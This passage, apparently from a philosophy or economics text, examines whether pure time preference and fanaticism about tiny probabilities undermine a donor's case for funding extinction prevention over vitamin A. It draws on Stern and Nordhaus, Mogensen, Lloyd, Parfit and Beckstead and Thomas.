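The donor's 10 billion lives a century come to 100 million (10⁸) a year. With a constant rate of pure time preference, a life beginning *t* years from now has a weight of 1/(1 + δ)^*t*. When we add these weights over a very long future, the sum comes to approximately 1/δ. So future lives have a total discounted value of about 10⁸/δ, and the grant's one-in-a-trillion chance is worth

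(10⁸ ÷ δ) × 10⁻¹² lives.

At a δ of 1 per cent, 10⁸ ÷ 0.01 is 10¹⁰, and a trillionth of that is 0.01 lives. At 0.1 per cent the result is 0.1 lives. To find the rate at which the long shot matches the vitamins, we set the expression equal to 286:

δ = 10⁻⁴ ÷ 286 ≈ 0.00000035, or about 0.000035 per cent a year.

At that rate, a life 2 million years from now still has half the weight of a life today. The table also covers the case where $1 million could cut the risk by one in 100 million, the figure implied by Greaves and MacAskill's rough estimate for AI safety.

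| δ a year | Discounted future lives | Value of a one-in-a-trillion cut | Value of a one-in-100-million cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10¹⁷ | 100,000 | 1 billion |
| 0.000035% | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 286 | 2.9 million |
| 0.1% | 10¹¹ | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 0.5% | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 0.02 | 200 |
| 1% | 10¹⁰ | 0.01 | 100 |

Almost any positive discount rate that an economist would propose makes the donor's original long shot worth less than the vitamins. The vitamins are still worth 286 lives, because they save children within a few years. At a rate of 1 per cent, all future generations together count for 10 billion lives, only slightly more than the 8 billion people alive today.

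Some cases for preventing extinction still hold under pure time preference. With the larger cut in risk, the extinction option beats the vitamins at any δ below about 0.35 per cent. A donor who trusts that estimate and accepts a rate of 0.1 per cent should still fund AI safety, though her reason would no longer have much to do with the distant future, because half the discounted value lies in the next 700 years.

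Discounting also makes much of the argument about the size of the future irrelevant. At 1 per cent a year, half the value lies in the next 70 years and 99 per cent in the next 463. A population with 100 million births a year is worth virtually the same whether it lasts for a million years or a billion. Space settlement could support the longtermist's case only if it produced enormous numbers of people soon. The donor's original grant would match the vitamins at that rate only if there were nearly 3 trillion births a year, starting now.

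### Stern and Nordhaus

The best-known dispute about discounting concerned climate change. In a review for the British government, published as a book in 2007, the economist Nicholas Stern called for large and immediate cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, an American economist who built one of the first models of climate and the economy, recommended starting gradually and making deeper cuts over time. They disagreed about several things, but the discount rate accounted for much of the difference between their recommendations. The two middle rows of this table swap Stern's and Nordhaus's values of δ and change nothing else.

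| | δ | η | *g* | *r* | Present value of $1 million of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Stern with Nordhaus's δ | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | $63,000 |
| Nordhaus with Stern's δ | 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 4.1% | $18,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,700 |

Stern would pay about 53 times as much as Nordhaus to prevent the same damage. Changing δ alone alters that figure by a factor of only about four. The rest comes from their different assumptions about growth and about how much less a pound is worth to the rich. The disagreement is therefore only partly about whether future people matter, though people often describe it that way. Stern set δ at 0.1 per cent to allow for the chance that humanity becomes extinct, and otherwise gave future welfare its full weight.

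The donor, by contrast, is counting lives, so η and *g* drop out and only δ matters. If δ is Nordhaus's 1.5 per cent, her long shot is worth about 0.007 lives. On Stern's view of pure time preference, it is still worth 100,000 lives, minus any deduction she makes for later extinction risks.

Stern and Nordhaus also disagreed about method. Stern took a *prescriptive* approach, choosing δ and η by asking what weight we ought to give to future people and to the poor. Nordhaus took a *descriptive* approach, choosing values that made *r* agree with the returns people actually earn on investments. δ has no independent moral meaning under this method. For example, Nordhaus could have adopted Stern's δ and kept the rate at 5.5 per cent by raising η from 2 to 2.7.

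The descriptive approach has a serious argument behind it. Suppose a project to cut emissions returns 2 per cent a year, while ordinary investments return 5 per cent. Future people would be better off if we made the ordinary investments and left them the proceeds. An official who ignores market returns may therefore choose a worse way to help them.

But the argument works only if we do leave them the proceeds. If we spend the money on ourselves, the victims of a flood gain nothing from the fact that we could have compensated them. Future people also take no part in the markets that set today's interest rates, which reflect how living people trade their own consumption now against their own consumption later. And the argument concerns the best way to transfer money. A donor can use it to decide whether to spend her $1 million this year or invest it and give more later, but it does not show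 that a child born in 2400 matters less than one born today.

Freeman and Groom describe a similar choice between a rate based on social welfare and one based on the returns available to private investors, and find that the gap between the two has narrowed. In June 2026, inflation-linked British government bonds yielded 1.7 per cent over ten years and 2.2 per cent over twenty, while their version of the Ramsey rule gave 1.875 per cent. They settled on 2 per cent before any adjustment for risk. The agreement is convenient for a finance ministry, but we can infer little about δ from it, because many combinations of δ, η and *g* produce the same total.

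### British and American rates in 2026

For most of 2026, HM Treasury's manual for judging public spending, *The Green Book 2026* (2026), set the British government's discount rate at 3.5 per cent for the first 30 years, 3 per cent to year 75 and 2.5 per cent after that. HM Treasury revised the manual's approach to discounting on 28 October, and the University of York (2026) reports that the headline rate is now 3 per cent. Ministers fully accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in Freeman and Groom's review and partly accepted another five.

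The old headline rate and the recommended one break down as follows.

| Component | Old rate | Freeman and Groom's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Growth (η*g*) | 1 × 2% = 2% | 1.25 × 1.5% = 1.875% |
| Possible economic disasters | none | −0.5% |
| Rounding, after comparison with other evidence | none | +0.125% |
| Risk (*L*) | 1% | 1% |
| Total | 3.5% | 3% |

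Both rates include pure time preference, but it makes up only a sixth of the new one. The 1 per cent for risk used to cover an unspecified mixture of existential risk, individual deaths and projects becoming obsolete. Freeman and Groom would keep the 1 per cent but use it as a premium to reflect that most public projects bring the greatest benefits when the country is already doing well. Their rate therefore doesn't separately account for the chance that future people will not exist.

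The same reasoning leads them to recommend a lower rate, 1.5 per cent, for projects that pay off mainly in disasters, such as pandemic preparedness and protection against the largest terrorist attacks. Disasters make people poor, and a benefit is worth more when it reaches people who have become poor. Pandemic prevention is also a longtermist cause, so this is a reason to value it more highly that does not depend on counting distant generations.

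Official rates also fall with time because nobody knows how fast the economy will grow, which is a separate reason from δ. Suppose the right rate for the next 200 years is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 3 per cent. At 1 per cent, £1,000 in 200 years is worth about £137 now, and at 3 per cent it is worth less than £3. The average is about £70, which corresponds to a single rate of 1.34 per cent, well below the midpoint of 2 per cent. Almost all of that average comes from the 1 per cent case. Freeman and Groom recommend 3 per cent for 30 years, 2.5 per cent up to year 75 and 2.25 per cent up to year 125. Beyond that, they would have officials analyse the effects on welfare directly, because tiny changes in the rate would otherwise determine the result.

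Health is the clearest example of why the donor cannot simply borrow a government's headline rate. The edition of the manual that HM Treasury used until October discounted effects on health and life at 1.5 per cent, on the grounds that an extra year of life does not become less valuable as incomes rise. That left 0.5 per cent for pure time preference and 1 per cent for risk. Freeman and Groom would instead put a rising money value on health and discount it at the usual rate, which they say would make little practical difference.

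American practice is closer to Nordhaus's approach. In 2023 the White House budget office set a rate of 2 per cent in its guidance document, Circular A-4. President Trump ordered its withdrawal in January 2025 and restored the 2003 version, which tells agencies to calculate costs and benefits at both 3 and 7 per cent. The 3 per cent rate reflects the return on long-term government debt, and the 7 per cent rate reflects the pre-tax return on private capital. Neither contains a separate term for pure time preference. Savers' impatience presumably affects the interest they demand, so both rates may include some of it, but nobody can tell how much. The 2003 circular also allows agencies to add a lower rate when a rule affects later generations, and acknowledges that comparing generations raises special ethical questions.

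The British rate is more transparent because anyone can see the 0.5 per cent and argue against it. CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, urged the Treasury to set pure time preference to zero because a positive value is "difficult to justify morally". The old guidance asked officials to test very long projects with pure time preference set at zero as well as at 0.5 per cent. Freeman and Groom recommend ending those tests and publishing the undiscounted benefits for each year instead, so that ministers can discuss fairness between generations separately.

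### What a survey can settle

Freeman and Groom argue for keeping δ at 0.5 per cent, based on the best available evidence and expert opinion. They admit that some accounts of welfare require a δ of zero and that good estimates of what society prefers are scarce, so much of their case depends on expert opinion.

The main survey is *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), by Moritz Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Frikk Nesje. They asked economists who had published on discounting in leading journals for an overall discount rate and for each part of the Ramsey rule, and received more than 200 responses. For pure time preference, the most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5 per cent and the mean was 1.1 per cent, with answers ranging from zero to 8 per cent. For the overall rate, the median was 2 per cent and the mean about 2.3 per cent, with answers ranging from zero to 10 per cent. More than three-quarters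 of respondents found an overall rate of 2 per cent acceptable.

The economists agreed much more about the overall discount rate than about its components. Many did not use the Ramsey rule. Putting their mean answers for δ, η (1.35) and growth (1.7 per cent) into the rule gives about 3.4 per cent, a full percentage point above the mean rate they recommended.

This matters little to a government, which needs only the total, but it matters a great deal to the donor. Her long shot is worth 100,000 lives if she follows the most common answer and 0.02 if she follows the median. The two answers differ by half a percentage point and the results by a factor of 5 million, so she has no sensible middle position to take. Averaging the results does not give her one either. If she were only 1 per cent confident that δ is zero, and weighted each result by her confidence, the long shot would still be worth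 at least 1,000 lives.

*Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, published in 2023, is a survey of philosophers by the same four researchers, and its title is the main finding. For example, if growth is 1.5 per cent, someone who sets δ at 0.5 per cent and η at 1 gets a discount rate of 2 per cent, and so does someone who sets δ at zero and η at 1.33. They can support the same carbon tax, but they would give the donor opposite advice. She is counting lives, so the only one of these numbers she can use is δ, which they set differently.

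Surveys of the public give less stable results. In the early 1990s Maureen Cropper and colleagues asked Americans to choose between programmes that would save lives at different dates. The median respondent treated one life saved today as equal to more than 40 saved in a century, which implies an annual discount rate of nearly 4 per cent. Shane Frederick showed in 2003 that the result depends heavily on how the question is asked, and other ways of asking suggested that people value present and future lives equally. Respondents may also have discounted future lives because they doubted that a programme would save anyone in 100 years, or thought medicine might have solved the problem by then. A survey needs to rule out such doubts to measure pure time preference.

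Even a perfect survey would establish only what people think. This matters to a government partly because citizens have some claim to see their views reflected in how officials spend their taxes, although future citizens cannot be surveyed. Expert agreement can also be evidence that a view is correct, if the experts are good at judging the matter and have thought about it independently. Economists are experts on growth, so their answers about *g* deserve weight. It is less clear that publishing on discounting makes someone an expert on whether a later death is less bad, and answers ranging from zero to 8 per cent do not suggest that the experts agree.

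People who think a survey could settle the question may understand δ differently. Greene argues that the dispute over time preference depends on whether we can criticise the content of people's preferences. If we cannot, a preference for earlier welfare is just a fact about people, and a survey is the right way to measure it. But the same view would prevent us from criticising a preference for welfare on Tuesdays, or for the welfare of people with one skin colour. Most people think such preferences can be criticised, and would still think so if a survey found that these preferences were common.

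## Judging the reasons for valuing later lives less

The donor cannot learn from surveys what δ should be, so she needs an argument for valuing later lives less. Economists and philosophers have offered several. Whether the weight of later lives ever stops falling matters more to her than whether it falls at all, and under a constant positive rate it never stops.

### Favouring nearer generations as relatives

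Most people think parents may buy their child an expensive present even though the money would do far more good for a stranger's child. In *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, Mogensen (2019) asks whether a generation may favour its nearer descendants in the same way. He calls this discounting for kinship.

1. We may give extra weight to the welfare of our relatives, and more weight the closer they are.
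2. The next generation are our children, nephews and nieces, and each generation after that is less closely related to us.
3. So we may give each generation's welfare less weight than the welfare of the generation before it.

Kinship here means whatever features of family relationships justify favouring relatives, so the argument doesn't depend on genes. It also doesn't imply that later people matter less in themselves. Simon Caney defends a zero rate by arguing that a person's place in time cannot lower her moral status. Mogensen replies that he cares more about his wife than about anyone else, yet he doesn't think other people have a lower status or that everyone ought to favour her. His reason for favouring her is agent-relative, and Caney's argument overlooks such reasons.

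Derek Parfit discussed the kinship argument for less than a page in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and raised two objections. One was that special relationships make no moral difference when we inflict grave harm, so kinship could not justify discounting the deaths our pollution will cause. Mogensen finds this hard to believe. Many people would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but they would have a much stronger reason not to if the one were their own child. He adds that the non-identity problem makes it hard to say that we harm people born a few centuries from now. The trolley reply is better because it also applies to people who will exist whatever we do.

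Parfit also objected that this kind of discounting has to stop at some point. Kinship adds to the concern we owe everyone, so a descendant forty generations away may get almost no extra weight, but she cannot count for less than a stranger alive today. A constant discount rate would eventually give distant descendants less weight than that stranger.

Mogensen accepts that the discount rate must fall towards zero. Economists usually avoid a falling rate because it can lead planners to approve a project now and reject it later without learning anything new. He thinks we might reasonably demand consistency over time from one person, but not from a society whose later members are different people with different loyalties. He therefore defends discounting for kinship but concedes Parfit's main point that kinship does not support a constant rate.

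Mogensen himself then identifies three limits to the kinship argument. First, the extra weight cannot be very large. A constant rate of 1.5 per cent would make one of us count for as much as 1,710 descendants living 500 years from now. To justify that by kinship, we would also have to favour one relative over 1,710 living strangers, which he calls "an excessive degree of clan loyalty". Second, kinship gives us no reason to prefer one stranger to another because of when they live. A citizen of a rich country who must choose between development aid and cutting emissions is mostly choosing between poor people today and poor people in the future, and she is related to neither. Third, since everyone has different relatives, there is no single δ for everyone to use.

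He thinks two of these limits disappear when humanity acts as a whole, as it might on climate change. Suppose two mothers who don't know each other each have a child drowning, beside a third child whom neither knows. Neither mother can rescue anyone alone, but together they can rescue exactly two children. Individually, each mother has no reason to care which other child is saved along with her own, but together they have most reason to save their own two. Similarly, everyone alive today might together have reason to favour the next generation, all of whom will be their children. No future person would be a stranger to this group, and its members could share one discount rate.

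There is still a limit on how steeply the world community may discount later lives, even though it has no living strangers. Alexander Dietz pointed out to Mogensen that we could discover human beings on another planet, and that their absence is morally arbitrary. We should therefore discount no more steeply than we could if they existed. Mogensen suggests that the weight of a later life should never fall below 1/500, apart from any allowance for extinction.

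It is also unclear how parents' reasons of this kind give rise to reasons for a group that includes them, since the group is not itself the child's parent. Mogensen leaves this question open. Even if it can be answered, the donor is not the world community. Both the 286 children and nearly all of the 10¹⁷ future people are strangers to her, so kinship gives her no reason to value the future people's lives less.

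### Nearness in time and shared communities

In the kinship argument, time is a rough guide to how closely people are related. In *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, Lloyd (2021) defends the bolder view, which he calls Robust Temporalism, that nearness in time always strengthens some of our duties, including the duty to save lives.

Lloyd imagines a woman trapped for life in a military bunker with two missiles. One will fire in five days and kill all 5,000 people in a town. The other will fire in seventy years and kill the 6,000 people who will then live in another town. She can deactivate only one. Many of the people Lloyd has asked think she should save the 5,000, and he offers an argument to explain why.

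1. Special relationships, such as friendship, strengthen our duties to one another.
2. People who can influence many of the same events share a moral burden, since any of those events might be one they have a duty to influence.
3. The woman shares almost all such events with the people of the first town. The people of the second town will come too late to affect anything that happens in the next seventy years.
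4. Sharing this burden is a special relationship.
5. So she has a stronger duty to each person in the first town.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Friends share a history, whereas the woman and the townspeople share only a set of events that they could in principle affect. Lloyd claims only that the premise is reasonably plausible and admits that he does not yet know how to define the degree of overlap between two people's sets of events.

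Lloyd has a better answer to Gregory Kavka's objection that a person's place in time should not affect her claim to our help, because her place in space does not. On Lloyd's account, a rescuer shares the same number of events with any two people who would die at the same moment, wherever they are. Lloyd can therefore discount for time when saving lives without also discounting for distance.

However, Lloyd accepts that nearness in time doesn't strengthen our duties to anyone who is not a moral agent, because only moral agents have duties and so only they can share the burden. This is awkward for the donor, since vitamin A programmes mainly serve children under five. Lloyd's argument gives these children no extra weight unless it is enough that they will become moral agents.

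The bunker case also supports much less discounting than it seems to. To prefer the first town, we need only count a life in seventy years as less than five-sixths of a life this week, which requires a discount rate of just under 0.3 per cent a year. People may also suspect that in seventy years someone will find another way to stop the missile or will evacuate the town. Lloyd stipulates that there will be little technological or social progress, but he does so to make the two towns equally easy to imagine, and evacuating a town requires no new technology.

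Like Parfit, Lloyd rejects a constant discount rate, because it would eventually make one life today outweigh a billion later ones. He also thinks we have a general duty to save anyone, however far in the future they live. So he thinks the weight of a later life must level off above zero.

He accepts that the priorities of people who discount in this way will sometimes change predictably. He compares them to a man who sets up a foundation to support his wife's archaeological museum, knowing that she will die and that he will later marry a cancer researcher. The man has reason now to commit the money to the museum permanently, but he will later have reason to wish he hadn't.

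Longtermism depends greatly on how low the weight given to later lives falls. Lloyd assumes that saving one life with bednets costs $3,500. On the most favourable estimate he cites, spending the same sum on preventing extinction from biotechnology would add 500 lives in expectation, nearly all of them very distant. If such lives count for less than about 1/500 of a present one, the bednets are the better choice. Lloyd finds it reasonably plausible that they do count for less, while Mogensen thinks the weight should never fall that low, but both have little more than intuition to support the number.

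The communitarian philosopher Avner de-Shalit argues that we have duties to later people because we can share a moral community with them. As Lloyd describes the view, we should favour people nearer in time to the extent that they are more likely to belong to our community. But communities don't change at a steady yearly rate. If a society kept the same values for a thousand years, its members would have little reason to discount over that period, whereas a revolution could end the community within one generation. The donor may also have more in common with her own country's citizens in 2100 than with families abroad today, so this view could count against the vitamins. Mogensen considers a similar bond between people who live through the same historical events, such as the Great Recession, and concludes that it is too weak to matter much.

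### Respecting citizens' preferences

Some economists defend discounting by appealing to democracy.

1. A democratic government should act on its citizens' preferences.
2. Citizens prefer benefits that come sooner.
3. So a democratic government should give later benefits less weight.

In 1963 the economist Stephen Marglin took it as an axiom that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present citizens. Parfit replied that this argument is about whether officials may overrule a majority. It doesn't help voters decide what to prefer, because they can't settle that by asking what they prefer. The donor also has to decide what to prefer, since she is spending her own money and has no voters to obey.

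A defender could answer that a government needs some rule, and that officials who ignore the public will lose power. That is a good reason for officials to be cautious, but most supporters of democracy also think majorities may not do whatever they like to people without a vote, such as children and foreigners. Future citizens cannot vote either, and by 2100 many of them will probably wish we had saved more.

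The second premise is also doubtful, because people's impatience about their own rewards may not reflect what they want from public policy. Lloyd cites a survey by Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews in which people who were more impatient for themselves discounted less when judging policies. Another study he cites found no correlation between impatience and support for four future-oriented policies. If so, the interest rates people accept on their savings are weak evidence of how much weight they want a government to give to later lives.

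Direct questions about later lives gave Frederick conflicting answers in his 2003 survey. In it, 64 per cent of respondents said that a death from pollution in 100 years was as bad as one next year. But the median respondent thought a programme would have to save 324 lives a century from now to be as good as one that saved 100 this year. Frederick also offered a choice between two programmes:

- 55 lives now and 105 in 25 years, a total of 160
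- 100 lives now and 50 in 25 years, a total of 150

A small majority, 54 per cent, chose the second, although it saves fewer people. Lloyd suggests that these answers are compatible, because people can think two deaths are equally bad and still think they have a stronger duty to prevent the earlier one. Respondents may instead have doubted that the later lives would be saved. A government that wanted to follow its citizens' preferences would first have to find out which explanation is right.

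### Excessive saving

Another argument concerns what a zero rate seems to demand of people alive now. *Positive Social Time Preference*, a chapter on climate policy, says that a zero rate, taken literally, has "either absurd or extremely radical implications". The best-known example concerns saving.

1. If δ is zero or close to it, each generation ought to save most of its income for later ones.
2. No generation has a duty to save that much.
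3. So δ must be well above zero.

We can derive the first premise from the Ramsey rule. Suppose that investments always return *r* and that the population stays the same size. The rule says that consumption should grow at a rate of (*r* − δ)/η. Wealth has to grow at the same rate to pay for this. Since income is *r* times wealth, the share of income that people should save is

(*r* − δ)/(η*r*).

The table shows the result when investments return 4 per cent a year.

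| η | δ | Share of income to save |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 97.5% |
| 1 | 2% | 50% |
| 1.25 | 0.5% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 49% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 31% |

Saving 97.5 per cent would leave people with a fortieth of their income to live on. They and their descendants would consume less than people in a society that saved half, and the extra investment would take almost 160 years to close the gap. The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that without pure time preference people should save at least two-thirds of their income, which matches the formula when η is 1.5. He called this an "incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation".

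The first premise depends heavily on the model. Raising η from 1 to 2 halves the saving rate without making later lives matter less. Mogensen notes that some assumptions about technical progress also reduce the sacrifice. A modest δ doesn't reduce it much. With the British values of 0.5 per cent for δ and 1.25 for η, people should still save 70 per cent. If η is 1, δ would have to be 3 per cent to bring the saving rate down to a quarter, and one person today would count for as much as 2.6 million people 500 years from now.

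Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. Parfit argued that our actual belief is that no generation has to sacrifice more than a certain amount for later ones. That belief limits our duties but does not reduce the value of later lives. Limiting our duties and discounting later lives have different implications when a choice requires no extra sacrifice. Suppose a government can bury nuclear waste at either of two equally expensive sites. One will leak in 100 years and kill 10 people, and the other will leak in 1,000 years and kill 1,000. A limit on sacrifice gives no reason to choose the second site, but at a δ of 3 per cent, that site is far better.

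An economist might reply that δ is only a convenient way to keep a model from implying that people should sacrifice too much. That may work when a government is deciding how much to save, but δ gives the wrong answer about the waste. It would also mislead the donor. Both of her options cost $1 million, so a limit on sacrifice gives her no reason to prefer either one.

### Endless futures

The last argument is mathematical. If there will always be another generation, treating all generations equally conflicts with other principles that seem hard to reject. We can write each possible future as a stream of numbers, one for each generation's welfare, and state two of these principles as follows.

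- **Equal treatment:** rearranging the same welfare levels among generations makes the outcome neither better nor worse.
- **Pareto:** if at least one generation gains and none loses, the outcome is better.

With only three generations the principles are compatible. The streams (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are equally good, (1, 0, 1) is better than both, and adding up the numbers gives the right answer each time. Now compare two endless streams, each of which continues to alternate between 1 and 0:

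- A: 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …
- B: 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

B is better by Pareto, because the second generation gains and nobody loses. But both streams contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so we can rearrange A to get B. The two streams are therefore equally good by equal treatment.

We can avoid this contradiction by applying equal treatment only when finitely many generations change places, because no such rearrangement turns A into B. But even this weaker principle, combined with Pareto, causes problems if we place further requirements on the ranking.

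In 1965 the economist Peter Diamond published a result that he credited to Menahem Yaari. If welfare can take any value from 0 to 1, no ranking of streams can satisfy both Pareto and the weaker form of equal treatment while also being *complete*, *transitive* and *continuous*. A complete ranking compares every pair of streams. In a transitive ranking, if one stream is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. A ranking is continuous if it meets the following condition. When we change a stream by smaller and smaller amounts for every generation, and each changed version is at least as good as the same other stream, the original stream is also at least as good as that other stream.

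To see why, suppose ten generations have welfare levels of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. If each gains 0.1, their levels run from 0.1 to 1. Raising only the first generation, from 0 to 1, gives the same ten levels in a different order, so the two changes are equally good. With a hundred generations spaced 0.01 apart, each needs to gain only 0.01. One endless stream can contain a group like this for every spacing, all sharing the same first generation at 0. So however small the gain, giving it to each generation in a group of the right spacing is as good as raising the first generation from 0 to 1. By continuity, changing nothing must be at least as good as raising it, which contradicts Pareto.

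In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra dropped the continuity requirement but required that every stream have a real number as its score, with better streams scoring higher. They proved that no such scoring satisfies both Pareto and the weaker form of equal treatment, even if welfare has only two levels, 0 and 1.

Their result follows from a family of streams, one for each real number between 0 and 1, in which every higher stream has infinitely many more 1s than any lower one. Changing a single 0 to a 1 must raise a stream's score but leave it below the score of every higher stream. Each stream therefore needs its own gap on the number line, and each gap contains a different fraction. There are more real numbers than fractions, so there cannot be a gap for every stream.

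One could give up scores as well and ask only for a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies Pareto and the weaker form of equal treatment. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that such rankings exist, using the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians prove that something exists without saying how to construct it. William Zame showed in 2007 that nobody can explicitly describe one. In 2010 Luc Lauwers showed, using only streams of 0s and 1s, that any such ranking implies the existence of a non-Ramsey set, which mathematicians also cannot construct without the axiom. So even if a suitable ranking exists, no government or donor could use it.

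A discounted sum avoids all these problems. It is complete, continuous and easy to calculate, and it satisfies Pareto. It violates only equal treatment, and some economists take this as a reason to accept a positive δ.

But we could give up completeness instead. Under one incomplete rule, a stream is better if it has a higher total up to some date and no generation after that date is worse off than in the other stream. This rule ranks B above A and can assess any sacrifice that affects finitely many generations. It cannot compare 1, 0, 1, 0, … with 0, 1, 0, 1, …, but few people would be confident about that comparison anyway. Leaving some streams unranked seems better than counting a life for less because of its date, though the rule will also fail to rank some real choices if our actions go on changing who is well off for ever.

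The donor's calculation assumes that humanity will last a billion years, so she can add up the numbers. She needs a rule for endless streams only if she takes seriously the possibility that humanity will never die out.

### Weights that level off and constant rates

The donor is choosing between vitamins that save 286 lives and a grant to prevent extinction, which is worth 100,000 lives without discounting. The arguments for valuing later lives less have very different effects on the grant's value.

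| Reason for discounting | Weight of a very distant life | Value of the grant in lives |
|---|---|---|
| Kinship, for the donor alone | Same as any stranger's | 100,000 |
| Kinship, for the world community | At least 1/500 | At least 200 |
| Nearness in time, judging by the bunker case | Less than 5/6 | Less than about 83,000 |
| Frederick's median answer, if the weight levels off after a century | 100/324 | 31,000 |
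| Frederick's median answer, as a constant rate of about 1.2% | Almost zero | 0.008 |
| A limit on sacrifice | Unchanged | 100,000 |
| Endless futures, with a δ of 0.00001% | Almost zero in the end | 1,000 |

Both rows for Frederick's survey use the same answer about the same century. Their results differ by a factor of more than 3 million because we make different assumptions about what happens after that century, which Frederick did not ask about.

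A weight of 1/500 would make the vitamins the better choice, by 286 lives to 200. But if the donor expected 10¹⁸ future people instead of 10¹⁷, the grant would be worth 2,000 lives at the same weight. Adding enough distant people can always make up for the discount when weights level off, but not under a constant rate of 1 or 2 per cent.

Over the periods governments usually consider, weights that level off can look just like those given by a constant discount rate. At 1.5 per cent a year, a life's weight takes 417 years to fall to 1/500. An official planning a flood barrier could therefore use a constant rate to represent kinship or nearness in time, but the donor cannot, because almost all the lives in her calculation come after those 417 years.

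The argument from endless futures allows a constant rate over thousands of years but doesn't require one. The weights need only fall fast enough to have a finite sum, as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on do. The argument also gives no reason to choose 1 per cent over 0.00001 per cent, and at the lower rate the grant still does more good than the vitamins. The argument from citizens' preferences would support a constant rate if citizens wanted one, but only for a government that ought to follow those preferences.

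The main reason to prefer a constant rate is consistency over time. If the weight of a benefit depends only on how far away it is, only a constant rate ensures that planners never reverse a decision merely because time has passed. But zero is also a constant rate, so if the donor wants this consistency and agrees with Lloyd that one life today can never outweigh a billion later ones, she has to set δ at zero.

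## Testing whether a theory of risk is fanatical

Even if the donor accepts the total view and sets δ at zero, her grant to prevent extinction is worth 100,000 lives only if a one-in-a-trillion chance counts in proportion to its size. Many people think some chances are too small to count this way.

### What fanaticism claims

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, defines fanaticism by comparing a gamble with a sure thing. Take any probability ε above zero, however tiny, and any finite value *v*, however great. Fanaticism is the thesis that some finite value *V* is always large enough to make the risky option better than the safe one:

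- Risky: value *V* with probability ε, and 0 otherwise
- Safe: value *v* for certain

Expected value theory ranks the gamble above the sure outcome whenever *V* is greater than *v*/ε, so it leads to fanaticism if there is no upper limit on how good an outcome can be. To be better than saving 286 lives for sure, a one-in-a-trillion chance must offer a prize of more than 286 trillion lives. A chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰ must offer more than 2.86 × 10¹⁰² lives, which is still finite.

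Fanaticism is a claim about every probability and every sure good, so we cannot tell from one choice whether someone accepts it. A donor who funds extinction prevention with a one-in-a-trillion chance of success, but refuses every bet with a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance however large the payoff, is not a fanatic.

Wilkinson's thesis is about which option is better. In the philosopher Christian Tarsney's version, everyone is rationally required to prefer the gamble once the prize is large enough. Someone could reject Tarsney's version and still think a reasonable person may take the gamble.

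Wilkinson's main example is Dyson's Wager, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson. You have $2,000 to give away. One charity would spend it on bednets and save one life for certain. The other would research how to compute with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the distant future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, blissful minds could run on positronium for ever, and there is a tiny chance that your money would bring infinitely many of them into existence. If you maximise expected value, you should fund the research even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰ and the bednets would save a billion people.

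In 2009 Nick Bostrom published a self-interested version called Pascal's mugging. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger claims magical powers and raises the promised reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. If Pascal values the wallet at ten happy days and gives the promise one chance in a quadrillion of being kept, any offer above 10 quadrillion happy days is enough.

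But bigger promises are harder to believe. If Pascal lowers the probability he assigns to the promise fast enough as the reward rises, he can keep his wallet even if fanaticism is true, because the thesis holds the probability fixed while the reward grows. The donor should be equally wary when someone raises the estimate of future lives from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ and assumes that her chance of making a difference stays the same.

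### The devil's deals

Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023) describes a series of trades that makes fanaticism harder to dismiss. On your deathbed, you hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years but has a 99.9 per cent chance of working. You accept, and he keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by 10 and the chance by 0.999.

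| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| About 27,600 | About 10²⁷⁶⁰⁰ | 1 in a trillion |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks good on its own, but if you make all 50,000, you give up a certain year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

If you stop at some point, you accept timidity, the thesis that no increase in the size of a good can make up for certain slight falls in its probability. More exactly, however strictly we define "slight", there is some payoff *x* and two slightly different probabilities such that *x* at the higher probability is no worse than any finite payoff at the lower one. Beckstead and Thomas show why it is so hard to avoid both timidity and fanaticism, which they call recklessness.

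1. Suppose timidity is false. Then, on some definition of "slight", a large enough increase in a payoff always makes up for a slight fall in its probability.
2. A finite number of slight falls takes us from certainty to any probability above zero.
3. So from any sure good we can build a series of gambles, each better than the one before, that ends with a gamble as improbable as we like.
4. If "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than the sure good.
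5. So fanaticism is true.

Every theory must therefore accept fanaticism, accept timidity, or deny transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas do not examine the third option in depth, though they think their argument gives some reason to take it more seriously. Denying transitivity would not help someone decide which of the devil's deals to take. If each deal is better than the one before, but the sure year is better than the last deal, then every ticket is worse than some other ticket, so no ticket is best.

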